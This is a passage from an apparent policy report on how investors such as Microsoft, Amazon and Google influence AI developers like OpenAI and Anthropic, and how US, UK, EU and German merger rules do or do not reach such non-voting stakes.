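Microsoft's part in choosing the new directors is better documented. On the Tuesday, Altman exchanged texts about candidates with Nadella, Microsoft president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott. The court first released the thread with most names blacked out, and GeekWire reported the missing names when Nadella testified in May 2026.

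Scott gave Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no". He suggested Bing Gordon, a games executive, but withdrew the suggestion when Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon. Neither candidate joined the board, and Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their links to Microsoft's competitors.

Microsoft was less successful in opposing Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary. Smith called him "too risky", Altman asked whether Microsoft would accept him, and Summers got the board seat. Microsoft's executives also proposed about a dozen names. Only one, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, is known to have joined the board, four months later.

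Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Both points are fair, but Altman was negotiating his return with the old directors and clearly wanted Microsoft to be happy with the result. Summers was seated over Smith's objection, so GeekWire's description of Microsoft's role as "something closer to a shadow veto" seems too strong. OpenAI might also have turned down a former Google executive without Microsoft's prompting.

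Microsoft may have had more influence over the kind of person the group considered. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety, Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing.

### An observer seat, taken and given up

Three days after the dismissal, Nadella said OpenAI's governance had to change because "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). An observer seat was a natural remedy because it would give Microsoft some warning of the board's plans. Microsoft got one by the end of November and gave it to Deannah Templeton, a longtime employee.

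Microsoft had previously been closer to OpenAI's board through a shared director. The investor Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards from March 2018 to March 2023, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). As an OpenAI director, Hoffman owed duties to OpenAI and did not represent Microsoft, and he had left eight months before the board surprised Nadella.

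Microsoft gave up Templeton's seat in July 2024, saying it no longer needed it because the new board had made good progress. Musk's lawyers argued that the real reason was pressure from competition authorities, but the judge found that they had offered no concrete evidence. The lawyers may still have been right, because in January 2024 the FTC had ordered Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over documents about their partnership, and a non-voting seat was easy to give up. The seat was never the main source of Microsoft's influence, which the UK competition authority later traced back to 2019.

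### What Microsoft's consent was worth

Microsoft's strongest formal right over OpenAI came from the first $1 billion it invested, in 2019. Under the partnership agreement, "Major Decisions" needed approval from investors who had contributed more than half of the money. These decisions included changes to OpenAI's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block any of them alone. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI but that its approval rights covered OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation.

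OpenAI wanted that conversion for its own reasons. *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous digest of the court filings, cites a plan that Altman shared with Microsoft in February 2022, which included taking the nonprofit out of "formal control". Microsoft therefore did not have to push OpenAI to restructure and could ask for something in return for agreeing. SoftBank's year-end condition also made a long negotiation expensive for OpenAI.

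The two companies argued over what OpenAI was worth. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. Microsoft probably gained from a low figure because it was exchanging a limited claim on profits for a percentage of the company. A claim worth $60 billion, for example, would equal 34% of a company worth $177 billion but only 17% of one worth $353 billion. In September 2025 the companies provisionally agreed on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft, which fell to 27% after SoftBank's investment.

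| Term | Before the restructuring | From October 2025 | By May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's return | Capped at about $92 billion, with the cap rising from 2025 | 27% of the stock, with no cap | No change reported |
| Cloud computing | Right of first refusal over new capacity | No such right, but OpenAI commits to buy $250 billion | OpenAI can sell its products on any cloud |
| Use of OpenAI's technology | Could lose future models if OpenAI's board declared AGI | Rights to 2032; an independent panel must confirm any AGI declaration | Licence no longer exclusive |
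| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Yes | Yes | Total payments reportedly capped at $38 billion |

Under the old terms, OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. OpenAI therefore had a serious threat of its own, which it gave up in October 2025 when Microsoft gave its consent.

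At OpenAI's $500 billion valuation, Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $135 billion. It's hard to tell how much of this Microsoft received in exchange for its consent. Microsoft already had a contractual claim on OpenAI's profits, and OpenAI would probably have needed its agreement to replace that claim even if the 2019 agreement had not mentioned "Major Decisions". The right to refuse most likely affected the terms of the restructuring much more than its direction.

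Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI used its new freedom to sign a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business. Further changes by May 2026, which GeekWire reported during Nadella's testimony, also mostly loosened Microsoft's hold. By then OpenAI had several cloud suppliers, and its annual revenue had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025.

### OpenAI's request to its own investors

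A developer that investors are eager to fund can put pressure on them instead. Hu, Tong and Cai (2024) reported in *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* that during its $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024, OpenAI asked investors not to back five companies it saw as close competitors. Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence were building large models, while Perplexity and Glean made search products. The request was not legally binding and did not cover investments that OpenAI's backers had already made.

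Accounts differ on how hard OpenAI pressed investors not to back its competitors. A person with knowledge of the deal told the Financial Times, in an article excerpted by OODA Loop, that OpenAI had offered investors a place in the round on the understanding that "you can't commit to our competitors". Altman denied under oath that anyone's right to invest had depended on this. He said the only restriction was that investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made "non-passive" investments in a competitor.

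In an earlier message reproduced in *Highlights musk v altman openai*, a collection of trial exhibits, Altman wrote that OpenAI now had the leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to back competitors, which few companies get to do.

xAI asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to forbid such agreements and failed in March 2025. It relied mostly on press reports, which the judge gave little weight, and could not produce a statement from a single investor. Its finance chief did say that one venture investor had refused to fund xAI because of the request, but submitted this too late. xAI had also raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors.

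The request may have deterred a few investors for a while. In February 2026 two of OpenAI's backers, Sequoia and Altimeter, were expected to join a funding round at Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026). According to Altman, passive investments were allowed, so the firms did not necessarily break a promise. Their expected participation suggests that OpenAI's leverage depended on being the company everyone wanted to fund, and by 2026 many of the same investors also wanted to fund Anthropic.

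### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

In early 2026 the US Defense Department insisted that AI companies let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which he said would force every military contractor to stop using its products. The department applied the label in March.

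Investors had a lot to lose. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from over 200 investors, about half of it in the previous month. Several investors tried to calm the dispute. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq were also in touch with Anthropic's executives and talked to other investors about possible solutions. Some investors reached out to their contacts in the Trump administration.

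Investors wanted Anthropic to avoid the designation, but that did not necessarily mean they wanted it to drop its limits on military use. Some were annoyed with Amodei for antagonizing officials, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". Others thought he could not back down without alienating employees and customers who admired his stance. Mathews (2026) interviewed six investors for *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* and found them split. One disagreed with Anthropic's position, while another said Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost the company money.

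Amazon's part is harder to interpret. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Hegseth and Jassy discussed Anthropic at a meeting, and that Jassy declined to take its side. Amazon could have given Anthropic some political support, but it sells cloud services to the military itself and had its own reasons not to offend Hegseth. Another investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked that investor to say nothing. A trade group that includes Amazon and Nvidia wrote to Hegseth to express concern, without naming Anthropic. Neither Reuters nor Albergotti names Google among the investors who pressed for a settlement.

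None of these reports describes an investor threatening to withhold money or chips. Amazon and Google both put billions more into Anthropic that spring.

Anthropic kept its position and went to court. In August, a federal judge struck down one of two parallel designations, along with Hegseth's order to contractors. In September, an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

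Refusing cost Anthropic little at first, because the military contract was worth only about $200 million, or 1% of its annual revenue. By September Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and it still refused. This is good evidence that investors could not easily persuade it to change course, but weaker evidence about what they could have achieved with real threats, because they were divided and seem not to have made any.

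### The cases against the test

| Case | Who wanted what | Right or resource used | What happened | Likely outcome without the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue target, 2022 | Microsoft wanted OpenAI to earn more | Its next investment | OpenAI expanded sales | The same, but later |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Microsoft wanted to keep the team together | Job offers to all staff | Altman returned within five days | Uncertain; perhaps a slower return |
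| OpenAI's new board, 2023 | Microsoft wanted no one tied to its competitors | Altman's wish to keep it happy | Two such candidates did not join, but Summers did | Possibly the same |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Microsoft wanted a large stake and lasting access to the technology | Its right to refuse consent | It got both and gave up some cloud rights | Restructuring on terms better for OpenAI |
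| OpenAI's request, 2024 | OpenAI wanted investors to avoid its competitors | Places in its funding round or access to information | Some may have held back for a time | Slightly more money for competitors |
| Defense dispute, 2026 | Some investors wanted Anthropic to settle | Persuasion and political contacts | Anthropic kept its limits and sued | The same |

These cases show that an investor with no votes can affect who runs a developer and the terms on which it restructures. They also fit the idea that investors' leverage works best when the developer needs something quickly and cannot get it elsewhere. But four of the six cases involve Microsoft and OpenAI, so the pattern may be due largely to one unusual relationship.

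It is unclear from these cases how often investors have influence, because outsiders see mainly crises and lawsuits. Musk's case made public years of private messages between Microsoft and OpenAI. Nobody has published comparable messages between Anthropic and Amazon or Google, which may be partly why Anthropic looks more independent. FTC staff saw confidential documents from all five companies. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) says that some agreements gave cloud companies the ability to "potentially influence" developers, but it combined or anonymized details where necessary to protect business secrets.

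Some influence would not appear even in a complete set of messages. If the managers of Tarn, the invented developer, drop a plan to rent computers elsewhere because they expect their cloud provider to object, the provider never has to say anything. In February 2021, while negotiating a new investment, Altman came close to putting this attitude in writing when he told Microsoft, "We want to do everything we can to make you all commercially successful."

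The record can also make an investor's influence look greater than it was. The texts about charging for ChatGPT would have done so if Altman had not mentioned his own timetable. Decisions that go against a major investor's interests are more informative, because the developer is unlikely to have made them to please that investor. One example is OpenAI's contract with Amazon, which came only after Microsoft had given up its right of first refusal.

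## United States merger rules and the deals they do not catch

American law requires the parties to most large investments to report them to competition officials before closing. This duty depends mainly on voting rights, so an investor who gets none can put billions of dollars into an AI developer without notifying the government first. Officials can still sue over such a deal, but they have to learn about it some other way.

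### Who has to file

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires the parties to a large deal to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, and then wait, usually 30 days, before completing it. Either agency can extend the wait by demanding many more documents. The notification requirement covers purchases of assets and "voting securities". In 2026 it generally starts at deals of $133.9 million, according to Steptoe's *The FTC Updates Size of Transaction Thresholds and Filing Fees*.

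Section 801.1(f) of the FTC's rules, like the Act, defines a voting security as one that lets its holder vote for the company's directors, now or after conversion. A share that carries a vote on mergers but not on directors doesn't qualify. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI may fall outside the definition because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board.

Suppose a technology company wants to invest $5 billion in Tarn, the invented AI developer, which has 50 million voting shares and 50 million non-voting shares. Tarn's shares are now worth $500 each, so $5 billion buys 10 million new shares.

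If the investor buys voting shares, it will hold 10 million of 60 million votes, or 16.7%. It must file and wait.

If Tarn's shares cost $1,000 each, the same money would buy only 5 million of 55 million votes, or 9.1%, and the investor might not have to file. Section 802.9 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Acquisition solely for the purpose of investment*, exempts a passive buyer that ends up with 10% or less of the voting securities, whatever they are worth. The buyer must have no intention of taking part in the company's "basic business decisions", according to the definition quoted in a letter to the agencies from MFA (2026), a trade body for hedge funds and other investment managers.

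The agencies read this exemption narrowly. An investor relying on it can vote its shares and may be able to ask for a board observer, but it can't nominate a director, according to JD Supra's *Further Guidance on the HSR Act*. Competitors generally can't use the exemption. Proskauer's *Passive Means Passive* cites Smithfield Foods, which did not qualify when it bought stock in IBP, partly because the two companies competed. Wilson Sonsini's *FTC Proposes Two Amendments to Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976* notes that this exclusion covers only actual competitors. If Anthropic's non-voting shares had carried votes, Google would probably not have qualified because its Gemini models compete with Anthropic's, while a memory-chip maker might have.

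If the investor in Tarn buys non-voting shares that can never gain a vote, it files nothing at any price.

Anthropic's Class N shares differ slightly because an unaffiliated buyer would acquire votes and would have to check whether to file. Even a purchase of Amazon's whole stake might not require a filing. Section 801.12 measures a holding by its votes for directors, adjusted for the share of the board those votes elect. The buyer would have about 9.3% of the general vote, which elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, so its holding would be about 4% (9.3% × 3/7). Leaving the founders' special share out of the calculation would give about 8%. Both figures are below the 10% limit for the passive exemption, so a pension fund with no plans to influence Anthropic could probably rely on it.

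The investor's $5 billion of convertible notes count as voting securities if they can turn into voting shares, even though they carry no vote yet. But section 802.31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Acquisitions of convertible voting securities*, exempts their purchase regardless of value. Section 801.32, *Conversion and acquisition*, treats a conversion as a new acquisition, so the investor must file and wait before it takes the shares, unless another exemption applies. The investor may have been one of Tarn's main backers for years by then.

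Amazon's notes convert into non-voting Class N stock, so neither the notes nor the stock seems to count as a voting security. Amazon could apparently raise its stake in Anthropic from 14.6% to 23.6% without a merger filing.

| What $5 billion buys | File before buying? | File later? |
|---|---|---|
| Voting shares with more than 10% of the votes | Yes | Possibly, for large further purchases |
| Voting shares with 10% or less, held passively | No | Possibly, if the investor buys more and is no longer passive or passes 10% |
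| Non-voting shares | No | No, but a later buyer who gains votes may have to |
| Notes that convert into voting shares | No | Yes, before conversion, unless an exemption applies |
| Notes that convert into non-voting shares | No | No |

### Contracts that work like votes

An investor that can appoint directors by contract may have as much power as one that elects them. FTC staff have answered lawyers' questions about such arrangements in informal replies that do not bind the Commission. In an exchange published by the FTC (2006), an investor planned to buy convertible securities and receive a contractual right to appoint 40% of the board. Its lawyer thought the securities might count as 40% of the company's votes, but the staff disagreed and treated the purchase as exempt.

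Non-voting securities can count as voting securities when the investor can already name a majority of the directors. In an earlier exchange published by the FTC (2001), a shareholder held non-voting securities that could convert into most of the company's votes, and an agreement with other shareholders already let it choose more than half the directors. The staff agreed that the securities counted as voting securities for as long as the agreement lasted. So an investor could name four of ten directors and still not have to file. A veto over loans or a cloud contract would make no difference, because neither lets the investor choose directors.

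Under section 801.90, however, officials must ignore any device that the parties use to avoid filing and look at the substance of the deal. In 2016 Toshiba wanted to sell its medical-equipment business to Canon and receive the money before its financial year ended. It transferred the voting shares to a specially created company for about $900, while Canon paid $6.1 billion for a single non-voting share and options to take over the rest. The Justice Department treated this as a purchase of the whole business, and in 2019 Canon and Toshiba agreed to pay $2.5 million each. The case would be hard to use against Amazon or Google, neither of which is reported to have a comparable option to take over Anthropic.

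Microsoft's investments in OpenAI before October 2025 came under different rules, because OpenAI's business was then a limited liability company rather than a corporation. For an unincorporated business, the test is whether the investor gains control, which the FTC's rules define as a right to at least half of the profits, or half of the assets if the business closes. Press reports in January 2023 said Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment, and 49% after that. Outsiders can't tell how Microsoft's lawyers applied the test, but the 49% share may have been chosen to stay below half.

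### Suing without a filing

A deal that needs no filing can still be illegal. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the agencies may challenge completed mergers, including those below the filing thresholds, though they rarely do. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids a company from acquiring "any part" of another's stock if doing so may substantially lessen competition. It sets no minimum percentage and does not require the buyer to gain control.

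The best-known case about a partial stake also involved a supplier that owned part of its customer. Between 1917 and 1919, the chemical company du Pont bought about 23% of General Motors. One of its executives told the board that the stake would "undoubtedly secure" GM's business in paint and similar products, and by the 1940s du Pont supplied about two thirds of GM's finishes. The government sued in 1949, about thirty years after the purchase. The Supreme Court ruled against du Pont in 1957 and ordered it to sell the stock in 1961.

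Du Pont's shares carried votes, but non-voting stakes can also be challenged. Dairy Farmers of America, a milk cooperative, had large interests in two dairies that competed to supply schools in Kentucky and Tennessee. After the Justice Department sued, the cooperative gave up its voting rights in one of them. A federal appeals court held in 2005 that the government's case could continue, because partial ownership may reduce competition even without control. The cooperative later agreed to sell its non-voting interest.

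The agencies' 2023 merger guidelines describe three ways a minority stake can do harm. The holder may influence the other company, compete less hard because it shares in that company's profits, or learn the company's secrets. Voting rights matter much less for the second and third harms than for the first.

The government could bring a case on these lines against Google's or Amazon's stake in Anthropic, but it would be difficult to win. Du Pont's stake helped to shut other paint makers out of GM, whereas Anthropic buys computing power from several suppliers. Owning a stake may lead Google to compete a little less hard, but nobody has measured the effect. Section 7 also exempts stock that a buyer holds solely for investment and does not use, "by voting or otherwise", to lessen competition. Google and Amazon would have trouble claiming to be pure investors while selling Anthropic so much computing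 power, but the government would still have to prove harm to competition.

Timing also favours an investor that does not have to file in advance. When a company does file, officials can ask a court to stop the deal before it takes effect. If they discover a stake years later, the developer may already have spent the money and designed its models around the investor's chips.

### Shared directors and observers

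Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions for small companies and minor overlaps. The government doesn't have to show that the arrangement harmed anyone. Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI, and the legality of this depended on whether the two were competitors at the time. Microsoft first named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report in July 2024, more than a year after he left OpenAI's board.

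Section 8 mentions directors and officers but not observers. In January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department argued, in a filing in Musk's lawsuit, that companies should not be allowed to use observers to get around the ban. Their concern is reasonable, because an observer can hear the same secrets as a director, but they were asking the court to read more into the law than it says. No appeals court seems to have settled the question. Amazon and Google have neither directors nor observers at Anthropic, so section 8 gives officials no obvious way to challenge their stakes.

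### What FTC staff found

The FTC can also study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The companies supplied material until September 2024. The commissioners voted 5–0 to let staff publish the results in January 2025, according to the FTC's announcement.

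FTC staff collected public figures showing that Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. The cloud companies also had rights to some of the developers' revenue. At least some of the five companies recognised in internal documents that a cloud company might one day buy its partner outright, though others were less keen.

The consultation rights were fairly modest. At least one agreement let the cloud company's leaders advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Staff noted that the companies used these rights to varying degrees.

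A stronger restriction concerned the release of new models. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively could not release a new model by itself before launching it on its partner's cloud, or reserve a much better one for its own customers. A cloud company marked simultaneous release as its "core ask" in an internal list. Under such a clause, the developer may have to wait if its partner isn't ready, although the clause does not let the cloud company choose the launch date.

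According to public reports, the developers' early commitments were to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. At least one cloud company had said publicly that its investment and the cloud contract were separate deals, but internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw them as linked. One cloud company listed a large spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership, which is similar to du Pont's reasoning about GM's paint. A cloud company also noted that building computers for its partner carried little risk, since it could rent them to others or use them itself if the partner ran out of money.

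Staff also found that a developer cannot easily move to another cloud. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later.

Various agreements gave the cloud companies access to their partners' models, training methods, chip plans, finances and customer numbers, and none of this access required a vote or a seat on the board. One cloud company tracked its partner's revenue weekly. One document described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into future demand for AI infrastructure. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models, and one of the five companies wrote about the risk of cloud partners "cloning" a developer's research.

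Staff anonymized so much that a reader can't tell whether Anthropic or OpenAI had to keep its models at parity across clouds. The confidential evidence stops in September 2024, before OpenAI restructured and before Google made about 90% of its investment in Anthropic. Staff wrote that they had not done a formal legal or economic analysis, and they took no position on whether anyone had broken the law.

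### The two commissioners who objected

Two of the five commissioners agreed to publish the study but disagreed with part of it. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) argued that Congress and the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked. He objected to the fifth section, in which staff suggested that the partnerships might leave other developers short of computing power and talent, tie developers to one cloud, and give cloud companies an unfair information advantage. Ferguson thought a quick study of three partnerships could not support these conclusions, and told readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

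Ferguson's criticism is fair, because FTC staff had no evidence from rival developers or smaller cloud companies, which they would have needed to judge the effect on competition. But the criticism does not weaken the staff's account of what the contracts contained. Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, still wanted the agency to stop large technology companies from protecting themselves from competition by controlling AI developers.

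Holyoak and Ferguson joined each other's statements. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) asked whether contracts between cloud companies and developers might include terms or design requirements that restrict what the public can say. Staff had not studied this question, and it was a useful addition because a cloud company could use such terms to shape a model's behaviour without affecting prices.

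### When officials asked Google to sell

The clearest attempt to remove a cloud company's stake in an AI developer came from a case about internet search. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. That November, the Justice Department and a group of states asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and give up its stakes in AI companies that might compete with search, including Anthropic. Because they sought this as a remedy for Google's monopoly, they did not have to prove that the Anthropic stake was itself an illegal acquisition.

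Anthropic opposed a forced sale, telling the court that it could lower the company's value and make it harder to raise money, which would weaken a Google competitor. In March 2025 the Justice Department withdrew the demand, citing evidence that a ban could have unintended consequences for AI, and asked only for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025 and issued the final judgment later that year. He refused to order the sale of Chrome but barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for several products, including its search engine and the Gemini app. He also required Google to share some search data with competitors. Google kept its stake in Anthropic. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

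The episode shows why officials may hesitate to break up such a partnership even when the law gives them an opportunity. The sale would have made Anthropic more independent, yet Anthropic preferred to keep Google as an investor. In early 2025 it still badly needed outside money. A forced sale would probably harm it less now that its shares trade publicly, although selling such a large stake quickly would still lower the share price.

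### Investigations and possible new rules

Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the FTC had opened a broad investigation of Microsoft, covering cloud computing, software licensing and AI, and in February 2026 that the agency was questioning Microsoft's competitors. No comparable American investigation of Amazon's or Google's stakes in Anthropic seems to be public.

The FTC also tried to get more information from companies that file, through a longer HSR form that took effect in February 2025. A federal court in Texas struck the form down a year later, and the old one returned in March 2026. DLA Piper's *Pre-2025 HSR rules to stay in place for now* (2026) reports that the FTC then asked to pause its appeal, hoping to propose new rules by the end of 2026. The firm expected the old form to remain in use into 2027. The dispute matters little for investments like Amazon's, because the form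 determines what a filer must disclose, not who must file. Mondaq's *Federal District Court Vacates Expanded HSR Premerger Notification Rule* notes that the ruling left the thresholds and exemptions unchanged.

Changes to the exemptions would matter more. In the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), the two agencies worried that companies were using convertible securities to complete large deals without review. They wrote that the deal may already have eliminated a competitor by the time the buyer converts and files. They also considered denying the passive exemption to investors that use their shares to influence a company's prices, quality or output.

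Investors want broader exemptions instead. MFA asked the agencies to exempt every holding of up to 10%, whatever the buyer intends. Officials proposed much the same in 1988, but Proskauer notes that opposition in Congress defeated the plan. Paul, Weiss (2026), a law firm, warned that new rules on convertible securities could affect many ordinary start-ups, which often raise money by issuing them. It estimated that any new rules would not take effect for at least nine months.

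The FTC could narrow the exemption for convertible notes, because that exemption is in its own rules. It has much less power over non-voting shares, because the Act itself limits the filing duty to assets and voting securities. Congress would probably have to change the law before Amazon or Google had to report a purchase of Anthropic's Class N stock.

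## Influence tests in Britain, the European Union and Germany

In the United States, an investor's duty to file depends mainly on the right to vote for directors. Competition authorities in Britain, the European Union and Germany consider how much influence the investor gains, by whatever means. Taking non-voting shares or convertible notes therefore doesn't by itself exempt a deal from their review. Between them, they have examined cloud companies' investments in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. In each case, the authority decided that it had no power to review the deal as a merger.

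### What each authority looks for

| | Britain | European Union | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest influence that counts | Material influence | Decisive influence on a lasting basis | Competitively significant influence |
| Main evidence | Votes, board seats, contracts, financial or supply dependence | Power to decide or block strategic decisions | A shareholding plus rights that add to its weight |
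| Can a side letter be enough? | It can contribute, and a strong one might be enough | Yes, if it gives a veto over strategy | Usually only with a shareholding |
| Can supply dependence be enough? | Yes | Rarely, and only with another link such as shares | Generally not alone |
| Must companies file first? | No | Yes, above the size thresholds | Yes, above the size thresholds |

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review an investment that gives the investor material influence, meaning the ability to affect a company's commercial policy. The two higher levels are de facto control, the ability to determine that policy, and legal control, usually through a majority of votes. According to *Open and shut*, an account of the British rules by the law firm Macfarlanes, the CMA can review an investment only if the investor acquires a level of control it did not have before. Moving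 from material influence to de facto control counts, but gaining more influence within the same level does not.

The law firm Weil notes that the CMA had spent years testing the limits of material influence in cases about minority shareholdings. The AI partnerships let it consider contracts too. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) explains that a contract for computing power may be enough for material influence if the developer comes to depend on the supplier, which could happen because the contract is exclusive or limits how the developer may sell its technology. The CMA may also consider whether a company would avoid some strategies because it expects the investor to object.

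The companies must also pass a size test. In 2024, either the developer needed more than £70 million of UK turnover, or the two companies together had to account for at least 25% of the supply of some product or service in the UK. The turnover threshold rose to £100 million in January 2025. A new "hybrid" test covers cases in which one company has at least a 33% share of supply and more than £350 million of UK turnover, and the other has some connection with the UK. Passing any one of the three tests is enough, according to Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime*.

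Under the EU's merger rules, the European Commission can review a deal only if it brings a lasting change of control. EU law defines control as the possibility of exercising decisive influence through "rights, contracts or any other means". A side letter could be enough if it let the investor block the company's budget, business plan or choice of top managers. Vetoes over a merger or winding-up don't count, because they are ordinary protections for minority investors. Under the Commission's guidance, a very important long-term supply contract or loan can sometimes give decisive influence when combined with a link such as a shareholding. Under the main size test, the companies need combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two must each have EU turnover above €250 million.

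Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, can review much smaller stakes. In 2008 it prohibited the Austrian group A-TEC from acquiring 13.75% of the copper producer Norddeutsche Affinerie, because low attendance at shareholder meetings would have let A-TEC block important resolutions. German law also covers any purchase that brings an investor to 25% of a company's capital or votes, even if the investor gains no influence. Non-voting shares count towards the capital. If all Amazon's notes converted, it would own 23.6% of Anthropic, just below the 25% threshold. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI is above it, so OpenAI's 2025 restructuring may have needed a German filing.

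A German filing also depends on size. The usual test requires combined worldwide turnover above €500 million, with more than €50 million in Germany for one company and more than €17.5 million for another. If the target's German turnover is too low, a deal worth more than €400 million may still need a filing if the target has substantial activities in Germany.

The three authorities would reach different conclusions about the cloud provider of Tarn, the invented developer. The provider owns half of Tarn's shares but has no votes. It supplies all of Tarn's computers and can veto large senior loans. Owning half of the capital is enough to meet the German test. In Britain, the veto and Tarn's dependence on the provider would probably amount to material influence. The provider would probably not meet the EU test, because a veto over one type of loan doesn't let it decide Tarn's strategy.

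### Mistral and Anthropic in Britain

The CMA published four decisions on AI partnerships of this kind in 2024 and 2025.

| Partnership and date | Main rights examined | Where jurisdiction failed | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral, May 2024 | Convertible bonds, computing and distribution contracts, possible joint research | No material influence | Size tests, effect on competition |
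| Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024 | Convertible notes, computing, distribution and licensing contracts, consultation rights | Size tests | Material influence, effect on competition |
| Google and Anthropic, November 2024 | Non-voting shares, convertible notes, computing and distribution contracts, side letter | No material influence | Share of supply, effect on competition |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025 | Investor vetoes, computing contracts, exclusive licence | No move from material influence to de facto control | Size tests, effect on competition |

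Microsoft's deal with Mistral was the easiest to decide. Microsoft had paid €15 million for bonds that would convert into less than 1% of the company, with no special veto or board seat. Mistral had promised to use Microsoft's cloud, but this covered only a modest part of the computing power it had contracted for. Mistral also sold its models through Amazon and others.

The Amazon case concerned Amazon's first $4 billion of Anthropic notes. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon could consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues and raise concerns with the company. Tech Monitor's *CMA approves Amazon-Anthropic $4bn AI partnership after Phase 1 probe* reported that Anthropic also had to tell Amazon first about any possible change of control, and that Amazon then had a set time to make a counteroffer. This right does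 not appear in the published text of the full decision. It is stronger than a plain right to notice, but weaker than a right of first refusal if Anthropic can still choose the other bidder.

The CMA thought that consultation rights could in principle contribute to material influence. It did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the CMA found no category of products in which the two companies' combined share reached 25%. Amazon denied having material influence.

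Two months later the CMA decided the question for Google. It had more evidence about the side letter in this case than is usual for such agreements. Google and Anthropic had signed the letter in October 2022 and agreed its latest version in August 2024. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) records that the authority first learned of the letter's rights on April 18, 2024, during the Amazon inquiry. In the published decision, the CMA describes Google's right to consult and advise managers on significant business issues but redacts the letter's other rights.

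The date matters because the CMA normally has four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation. That period starts when the deal takes place or, if later, when the important facts become public or reach the CMA. So if a secret side letter gives an investor material influence, the four months don't start while the letter stays secret.

The CMA thought the consultation right alone was unlikely to give Google material influence, partly because other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things from Anthropic. Anthropic also bought computing power from Amazon, its main cloud provider, and sold its models through several channels. The companies' internal documents showed extensive contact, but it was mostly technical, and the CMA found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when setting its commercial policy.

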